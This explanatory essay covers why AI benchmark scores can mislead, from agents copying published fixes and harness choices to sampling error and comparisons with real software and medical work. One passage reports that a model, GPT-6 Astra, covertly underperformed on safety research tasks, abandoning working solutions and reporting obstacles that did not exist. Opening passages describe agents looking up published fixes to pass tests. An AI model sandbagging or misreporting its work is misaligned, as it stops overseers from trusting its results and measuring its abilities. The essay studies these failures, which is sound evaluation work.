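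Telling the agent not to look up solutions takes even less work. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), an instruction to write original solutions sharply reduced lookups by three open models and had little effect on their ability to solve problems. Poolside's instruction to its own model reduced lookups but didn't stop them. Even so, a clear rule makes it fairer to mark a copied solution as a failure.

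Reviewing transcripts, which record what the agent read, wrote and ran, can reveal ways to reach the answer that nobody thought to block. NIST recommends that testers check transcripts for cheating and use AI tools to make this practical. But these tools make mistakes. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, AI judges agreed with people 87.8% of the time. If a judge is wrong about one attempt in eight, a tester can't easily distinguish a low rate of lookups from the judge's own errors. Poolside's judges look only for kinds of lookup that the team already knows about, so people still have to read samples. Simple rules can be too harsh. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* fails some otherwise successful attempts for using a command that reads project history, whether or not the agent found anything useful. A transcript also can't reveal that the model remembered an answer from training, unless the model mentions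 it.

Only a rerun with the routes to copying closed shows how many points copying added. The rerun roughly doubles the cost of testing, and chance affects the result. With 731 items, the difference between two runs has a margin of error of four or five points if the runs are independent. The 14.1-point and 20.7-point drops in Cursor's tests are well outside that margin, but a drop of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The difference can also overstate how much copying helped, because the closed run also removes access to documentation and other ordinary help.

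Models no longer need to look up the published fixes to score highly. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which left 642, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of them without network access. It may still remember some of the fixes, because they are older than the model.

### When looking things up is part of the job

Adams and colleagues object that blocking the web completely can make a test seem artificial, because engineers search the web and reuse other people's code every day. One of Poolside's agents, working on a graphics task from another benchmark, found a similar program on its author's website. The program wasn't the answer, but it was a useful example to work from. Adams and colleagues don't think testers can simply dismiss this as cheating, because adapting the solution from a related problem is an important engineering skill.

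Whether looking up a fix makes a score misleading depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Suppose one firm runs an old version of Django and wants an agent to carry over fixes from newer versions. The agent's job is to find those public fixes, so the 87.1% scored with open access is the better guide. If another firm wants to repair its own private code, for which no published fix exists, the 73.0% is much more relevant.

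NIST can count a model's behavior as cheating even if the model breaks no stated rule. An agent that copies a fix may not have violated its instructions, but its success isn't evidence that it can repair a new bug. A safety team may want to run both the closed and open versions of the test. The closed run gives a better estimate of how well the model repairs code by itself, and the transcripts of the open run show whether it looks for the answers when it can.

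## Checking test conditions, preparation and chance

The same model scored 87.1% and 73.0% on the same 731 items, with only the test conditions changed. Smaller changes unrelated to cheating can also move a score by several points. A score therefore depends on the harness and the tester's choices as well as the model. It also depends on how much the model was trained on the test's format, and on luck.

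### Three MMLU scores for one model

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that its top model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the scoring code. Three programs were in use, with different rules for what counts as an answer.

- **The original program**, from MMLU's designers, compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. A model can earn the point even if it would rather have written some other word.
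- **HELM**, from Stanford, requires the model to write the right letter.
- **EleutherAI's program**, in its version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text of the option.

The prompts differed slightly too. EleutherAI's left out the line that names the subject, for example.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
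| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by seven or eight points in the first two columns and loses to it by four in the third. The two weakest models each get their highest score in the third column. They probably hadn't learned to connect a letter with an option, but could identify, to some extent, which text was more likely to be true. None of the three programs is simply the correct one. EleutherAI's volunteers later changed their code to match the original, which at least made the leaderboard's scores comparable with those in published papers.

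By 2024 such disagreements were usually smaller. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) lists two MMLU scores for each model, and the two usually differ by no more than two points. Mistral 7B's scores, however, are 60.1% and 56.6%.

The order of the answer options also affects scores. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) moved the right answer to the same letter throughout MMLU and retested 11 open models. Llama2-7b normally scored 41.8%, but it scored 66.4% when the answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D. Yi-34b, the strongest model tested, ranged from 66.2% to 78.1%. The standard test spreads its right answers over all four letters, so a model's preference for certain letters partly cancels out.

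Alzahrani and colleagues also shuffled the options in three subjects, after checking by hand that no option depended on its place (as "all of the above" does). Yi-6b's score fell from 41.3% to 33.0%, and its rank from third to ninth. They suspect that some models have overfitted to the benchmark's style, but they couldn't check this without the training data. Chance may also explain some of the changes in rank. The three subjects together have only about 300 questions, so each score has a margin of error of five or six points, and about six points separated third place from eighth before the shuffle.

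On the full test, replacing the answer letters with rare symbols or changing the scoring method moved some models up to eight places in the rankings. Small changes to the wording of the instructions had little effect. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and the smaller ones moved the most, so the rankings of today's leading models may change less.

### One model in several SWE-bench harnesses

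A SWE-bench score depends on more choices than an MMLU score, because the harness determines which tools the agent has, how long it can work and how many attempts it gets. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of February 2026. Three of the top seven entries used Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic had published a fourth score for the model at launch.

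| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Effort setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | not listed | 80.9% |
| live-SWE | medium | 79.2% |
| Sonar | not listed | 79.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | high | 76.8% |

The range is about four points. The runs used different effort settings, so they weren't a controlled experiment, and luck could account for much of the range. The range is wider for Claude 4 Sonnet, which resolved 76.8% of the items in EPAM's harness and 70.4% in OpenHands, a difference of 32 items. Only 2.4 points separate the top seven places on the February leaderboard, so changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model.

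Disputes about harnesses are hard to settle from outside. Reiter (2025), in *good leaderboards gamed*, reports that Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accuses the company of adjusting the set-up to favour its own model, but accepts that the adjustments could perhaps be justified. An outsider's harness may also suit a model badly, so outsiders can't tell from the gap alone which test was fairer.

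The number of attempts changes what a score means. Two models could each resolve 60% of 500 bugs in a single attempt, where the first always solves the same 300 and the second has a 60% chance of solving any given bug. If a bug counts as solved when any of three independent attempts succeeds, the first model still scores 60% and the second scores 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A user who can recognise a good patch would benefit from the second model's extra attempts, but one who can't would have to pick a patch at random, which would work only 60% of the time.

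Anthropic's 82.0% score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between these cases because another model chose among several attempts without seeing the hidden tests. Ordinary runs scored 77.2%. The higher score is legitimate for a system that costs several times as much per bug, but a buyer who plans to run the model once should use the lower one.

### Practice on the format

Two models with equal knowledge may score differently because one was trained on more four-option questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call such preparation "training on the test task". They use the term for both benchmaxxing and ordinary decisions, such as adding question-and-answer text to the training data or choosing the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. They consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and ask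 how much it distorts comparisons.

They tested 56 base models and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, when developers had begun to report such practices. A newer model may score higher simply because its developer used more computing power, so they fitted the equation

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*.

*A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used to train it, *c* is the level of computing power (on the log scale) below which models only guess, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

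Their remedy is to train every model on the same relevant data before testing it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. The older models improved a lot, some from chance accuracy to well above it, while the newer ones gained little. After this training, *θ* was small and no longer statistically significant.

Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the practice only to some of the older models, which gained about the same advantage as the newer ones had shown. That advantage disappeared once all the models had practised. The second used HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions), which the leaderboard scored by the probability of each answer's text. Newer models had no clear advantage on these benchmarks until the researchers rewrote the items in MMLU's format. Memory of the test items can't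 easily explain an advantage that depends on the format.

The result means that part of the rise in MMLU scores at a given level of computing power came from preparation. Newer models may still be better, since many of them were also trained with more computing power. The preparation may still help a buyer who uses a model without modifying it, if the buyer's work resembles the test.

Giving models the same training before a test also makes benchmarks agree more. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters the same training for each of 24 benchmarks, which did not include MMLU. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Ignoring ties, two benchmarks would put a random pair of models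 in the same order about 76% of the time before the training and 88% after. Zhang and colleagues recommend this method for people who will train a model further for their own task, and ordinary testing for people who will use a model unchanged.

This remedy is limited because someone has to find suitable practice material. MMLU's own training questions, for instance, are mostly about reading comprehension. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, March 2026) presents a method that needs only one solved example. The model first practises on that example by reinforcement learning, then on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. For each benchmark question, it writes 32 responses and earns a reward for those that agree with the majority.

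They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions of it that other teams had trained to reason better. The trained versions' reported scores were about 27% higher on average, and the gap almost vanished after the practice. For a small Llama model, the gap on MATH500, a set of competition problems, shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. Some models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept their lead.

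Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. That may be too strong, because the practice in their experiment is several hundred steps of reinforcement learning on maths problems, much like the training it is supposed to correct for. The experiment shows that the base models can catch up quickly, but not how much of this comes from learning the format and how much from learning to reason better. Overfitting to the particular questions is a smaller worry, since models did about equally well on a half of MATH500 that they hadn't practised on.

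Neither version of the remedy is in established use on SWE-bench. Majority voting works poorly for code, as Wang and Heckel acknowledge, because two correct patches can look different. Outsiders usually can't retrain the leading closed models. The nearest substitute is a retest with altered tasks, like MaxxBench, which can reveal overly specific practice but doesn't make the models' preparation equal.

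### The margin of error

Even with a fixed harness and equal practice, a score depends on which items happen to be in the test. If the items are independent and the model's success rate on such items is *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* items is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 80% on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.16/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% range extends about twice that far on each side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. For a score of 90%, the range is 0.5 points either way on MMLU's 14,042 questions and about six points either way on a single MMLU subject with 100 questions. These ranges cover only chance, and faulty items can shift a score further in one direction.

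Repeating the test removes only some of the uncertainty in a score. Suppose a model always solves 70% of the test's 500 bugs, never solves 10%, and solves each of the other 20% half the time. It averages 80%, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Averaging many runs removes this variation but lowers the standard error only from 1.8 to 1.5 points, because these 500 bugs may be easier or harder for the model than other bugs would be.

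The items aren't really independent either. Two bugs in Django have more in common than a bug in Django and one in Astropy, so a model that knows Django well will tend to solve many of its bugs together. If any two items from the same project have a correlation of *ρ*, and the projects have *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on items each, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + *ρ*(Σ*n*ᵢ²/*n* − 1)).

For Verified, Σ*n*ᵢ²/*n* is about 129, mostly because of Django's 231 items. A correlation of 0.01 between items from the same repository would raise the standard error from 1.8 to 2.7 points, and a correlation of 0.05 would raise it to 4.9. On MMLU, a correlation of 0.01 between questions in the same subject would widen the margin from ±0.5 to at least ±0.9 points. These correlations are illustrative because the true values differ between models.

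Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. A claim about how well a model repairs bugs in Python projects generally should use the wider range, because the 12 projects are a small sample. The differences between projects can be ignored if the claim is only about these 12, in these proportions. The count of 400 solved bugs out of 500 has no sampling error if it is used only to describe those 500 bugs.

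### Comparing two models on the same items

A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score, because both attempt the same items. Items that both solve or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. If model A alone solves *b* items and model B alone solves *c*, the difference between their scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

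Suppose A scores 80% on Verified and B scores 77%, a difference of 15 items. If the two had taken separate tests, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points, and the lead would mean little. On the same test it depends on the overlap:

| Only A solves | Only B solves | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items | 15 items | 3 points | 2.6 points |
| 65 items | 50 items | 3 points | 4.2 points |

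A's lead is probably real in the first case but could easily be luck in the second. A reader can't tell from the percentages which case applies, so a developer who claims a small lead should publish the result for each item.

### Reporting the best of several

Picking the best of 20 equally able versions adds about three points to a score of around 80% on Verified if the versions' scores vary independently. The middle column below gives the expected excess for other numbers of versions. Independence is a strong assumption because all the versions are tested on the same items. An unusually easy set of items raises all their scores, which doesn't add to the excess from picking the best. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.75 between the versions' scores, which halves the excess.

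| Versions tested | Excess of the best score, independent | Excess, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |

The top score on a leaderboard is inflated in the same way, even if every entrant submits only once. To estimate the excess, Xu and colleagues drew 5,000 smaller random tests from the 500 Verified items and ranked all 173 entries on each. An item could appear more than once in the same test. They averaged how far the winner's score on each small test exceeded its score on the full one, then scaled the average down to allow for the size of the full test.

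By this estimate, luck with the items accounts for 0.9 points of the top score of 79.2%. With 173 equally able and independent entries, it would have accounted for nearly five points, but the real entries differ in ability and tend to solve the same bugs. In a separate check, drawing items from the same repository together instead of one by one raised the correction only from 1.12 points to 1.16.

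Even 0.9 points is a lot at the top of this leaderboard, since seven of the 13 increases in the Verified record in 2025 were smaller. In the redrawn tests, each of the two tied leaders came first about 30% of the time, and the third entry did so 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that the benchmark can't rank. When they chose winners on half of a benchmark's items and retested them on the other half, the correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73 across 14 benchmarks. The correction doesn't account for leaked items or for developers who publish only their best result.

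An example of the latter comes from Chatbot Arena, a different kind of leaderboard, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

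The private scores are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained. To see what gain was possible, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the difference is noise, but a company that could hide the lower score would have moved up four places without a better model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though that gap may include a real difference in quality.

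The paper's simulated estimates are less reliable because in one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which made the two Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and it doesn't affect the count of private versions. They recommend that the site publish every score and limit each company to a fixed number of private tests, for example three at a time.

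MMLU and SWE-bench have no organiser who could enforce such a rule, because developers can run both tests on their own computers as often as they like. A developer can remove some of the excess by using one run to choose a version and then reporting that version's score from a fresh run. This removes the luck of the first run, but the developer would need to test on new items to detect whether the chosen version just happens to suit these particular 500 bugs.

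### Scores that are too low

Most of these problems can also make a model look weaker than it is. EleutherAI's program gave LLaMA-65B a lower score, 48.8%, although the model's knowledge was the same. The small Llama base model that Wang and Heckel tested had a reported score of 0.6% on MATH500 and reached 40.5% after practice. In a test of clinical diagnosis, their method raised the score of MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model from Google, from 69.4% to 86%. These models already had most of what they needed to do well, but the ordinary test didn't show it.

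A model may also put less effort into some tasks than others. In November 2026, OpenAI said in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" that GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship model, sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety research and reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, researchers tested this by changing only the names, comments and documentation in the same code, so that a task looked like research on either AI safety or AI capabilities. Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

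Open refusals explain little of the gap, which was still five points when the researchers excluded them. It shrank to 0.75 points when they also removed every attempt in which the model's private reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. The doubts may have caused the poor work, though tasks that raise doubts could also differ in other ways. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, to about nine points. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes Marcus Williams as saying there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams's simpler explanation is that the model finds the tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly.

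None of this suggests that Astra holds back on ordinary bug repairs, so a buyer has little reason to adjust its SWE-bench score. A safety team has more reason to worry, because it may use a low score to rule out a dangerous skill. The tasks that test for such skills are also the ones most likely to make a model hold back. The team can describe the same tasks in more than one way, as OpenAI did, and run them in several strong harnesses. The highest score matters most for its purpose, once that score is lowered to correct for picking the best of several runs.

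## Checking scores against real work

A model's score can come from fair tests, run under normal conditions and without cheating, and still overstate how useful the model is. Paying users care about outcomes outside the test, such as whether a project accepts the model's code or a patient gets the right advice. The most important check for them is therefore criterion validity, which is how well scores predict those outcomes.

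Researchers rarely check scores against real work because it is slow and expensive. Collecting real outcomes usually means paying skilled people or following a workplace for months, and by then developers have often replaced the models. A strict check also needs many models. If researchers found a correlation of 0.8 between scores and real results across five models, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about −0.3 to nearly 1. Most studies cover only a handful of models, so they are better evidence of how far results fall short of scores than of whether a higher score predicts a better result.

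### Would the maintainers merge the patch?

METR ran the most direct check of SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 items. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches in private copies of the projects on GitHub and decided whether they would merge each one or request changes. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

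METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, but it told them that the patches had passed automated tests, since the maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions their project made years ago. To measure this, METR mixed 47 of the original human patches in with the models' patches. The projects had merged all 47, but the reviewers approved only 68%. METR treats 68% as the best result anyone could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

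On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and the unadjusted rate was about 35 points below. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the items and would have had about 23% of its patches merged, or 33% after the adjustment. Roughly four in ten passing AI patches were good enough to merge, compared with nearly seven in ten human ones. If the adjusted ratio held for a model that scores 80% on Verified, about 230 of its 400 passing patches would count as acceptable.

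The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 human patches. Its margin of error is about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. That alone means the gap could be from 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so one person's strictness could account for much of that difference.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. It checked 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests are more common than METR's check found. If so, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

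### Why the maintainers said no

Some rejected patches fixed the bug but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug at all, so part of the gap comes from wrong patches passing weak tests.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. Claude Opus 4 turned many outright failures into patches with only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but wrote substantially worse code by the maintainers' standards.

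The maintainers' objections went beyond finishing touches. METR also counted how many patches the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. Before any adjustment, the models still scored about 24 points lower by this easier standard than they did on the tests.

METR also estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, by fitting a curve to the results using OpenAI's estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer.

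| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Task length by tests | Task length by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the task length based on the tests is about six times the maintainers' figure. The exact ratio means little because it ranges from 2 to about 20 across the five models, the time estimates come in only four broad bands, and the benchmark has little data near figures like two minutes. A much safer conclusion is that the tests overstate the length of task a model can finish to a maintainer's satisfaction.

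It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference could be due to chance. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

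According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap would close quickly. He may be right, but the study can't test this because it includes none of the models that have since raised the top score on Verified to 95%.

The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage. Human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it, and the merged human patches are the result of that process, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and it suspects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems. These acceptance rates are a better guide for a firm that wants to merge an agent's first attempt than for one whose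 engineers will send patches back with comments, since revision should raise the rate.

### Code that passes now and causes trouble later

A patch can pass the tests and satisfy a reviewer but still make the code harder to change later. SWE-bench can't detect this because every item starts from code that people wrote and ends when the tests have run.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, March 2026) tests agents by having them repeatedly extend their own programs. Its revised version has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to handle Python files, and later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that assumes throughout its code that every file is Python will have a lot to rewrite. At each step, the agent starts a new session with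 the new instructions and the code it has written so far. It can't see the tests, which include those from all earlier steps.

None of the 15 models completed any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test on 14.8% of the steps. Excluding tests carried over from earlier steps raises this to 28.1%, so much of the low score comes from earlier mistakes that the agent never fixed.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. One measure, structural erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. They give each function a mass of

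complexity × √(lines of code),

and define erosion as the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. A function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines has a mass of 120. Ten small functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each also have a total mass of 120, so a program made up of these 11 functions has an erosion of 50%. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 Python projects on GitHub, and its average level was twice as high in the agents' code. Telling the agents to avoid bloated code lowered erosion considerably from the start but generally didn't stop it from growing.

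The comparison with human projects is loose because a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a change in a project's history may affect a single line. The agents' code should therefore change more per step. Higher erosion also does not prove that the code is harder to work with.

Two other studies tested that more directly by giving agents the same task on human-written code and on agent-written code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of some functions from projects in SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks. An agent rewrote the missing functions, and the researchers kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests. The agent then tried to fix the benchmark's original issue in both versions. It did worse on the agent-written version in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark. The largest drop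 was 13.1 points, but drops on Verified were only one to six points. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors predicted failure better than the usual measures of complexity.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-Maintain, a benchmark built from 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes, as in SWE-bench, and once starting from its own. The researchers tested five agent systems with two models each, for a total of 1,996 pairs of runs.

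| Starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The whole disadvantage comes from code that was already failing. In one project, the agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. Its function split the string into lines but dropped the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the program accept strings. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it copied the faulty method and failed again.

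Code that passed the current tests could still cause failures later. In another project, the same agent made a scheduling library work with Python 3 by changing only the lines that the task required, whereas the developers added a definition that covered the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But code that the project added later relied on that definition, so most of the third task's tests failed with the agent's version.

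The two studies seem to disagree about agent-written code that passes its tests. Patel and colleagues found that it was somewhat harder to build on, and Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage. Memorisation could explain part of the difference, though neither study tested this. Most of the items in the first study come from SWE-bench and its relatives. Their published fixes fit the human version of the code exactly, so a model that has memorised a fix can easily reuse it on that version. The projects in SWE-Maintain are mostly small, and models may have memorised fewer of their fixes.

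SWE-Maintain also puts agents in unusually difficult conditions, because they never see the tests they have failed. In an ordinary project, the tests for a finished task become part of the code, and anyone can run them before starting the next one. The 14-point drop is most relevant to a firm that plans to let an agent make one change after another without checking the results.

### From coding to finished software

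The best-known workplace experiment seemed to contradict the benchmark scores. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% range: 2% to 39%), according to a METR update (2026). The leading models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the items in SWE-bench Verified without human help.

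Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero (from 38% less to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second).

METR thinks these figures understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each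 task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models speed developers up, but it calls this kind of trial unreliable now.

Company records cover more work but lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

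Goodhart's law readily applies to a public target for a countable output, so the researchers looked for signs of gaming. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had been splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. The increase also followed each developer's own use of AI, and output changed little when the company announced the target. These checks make simple gaming unlikely, though they don't show how much the extra code was worth.

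The share of the increase caused by AI is uncertain. The estimated average effect of adopting it ranges from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The gain was 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, and the 12% could be due to chance. This difference matters when extrapolating from SWE-bench, whose projects are mostly old.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure misses security holes, gradual decay of the code and bugs that nobody has noticed. The pressure on reviewers extends beyond one company. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 respondents, 77.8% reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones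 became common.

AI tools have increased coding activity much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub to match developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers with the full set of tools, including agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores had more new apps, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

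Demirer and colleagues explain this with a bottleneck. AI speeds up the writing of code, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

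where *A* is the code coming in and *H* is the human effort spent on it. Both start at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 (the 180% increase) and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

All of these studies measure a whole workplace, not just the model. The result depends on how well people know the tool, how old the code is, how much time reviewers have and what managers reward. A model could write perfect patches and still add little if nobody had time to review them. The size of the gain at work is therefore weak evidence of whether a benchmark score was too high.

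To test whether a higher benchmark score means better results at work, researchers would need to give comparable teams different models and see whether the teams with the higher-scoring model did better. He et al. tried to separate the effects of three successive Claude models but couldn't, because each release coincided with a steep rise in use across the company. When they entered a fake release date into their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

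Before buying a model, a firm can run a small version of METR's review. It could give two models the same 100 old bugs from its own code, mix in some human patches, and have its engineers judge all the patches without knowing who wrote them. If the engineers accepted half of a model's patches, that result would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one METR found.

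### Medical exams and medical advice

For knowledge tests, the best evidence comes from medicine. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a randomised trial with other researchers on 1,298 people in the UK (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Each participant read a scenario describing a patient at home, then had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and a separate group of doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

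| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The people using the models chose the right action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

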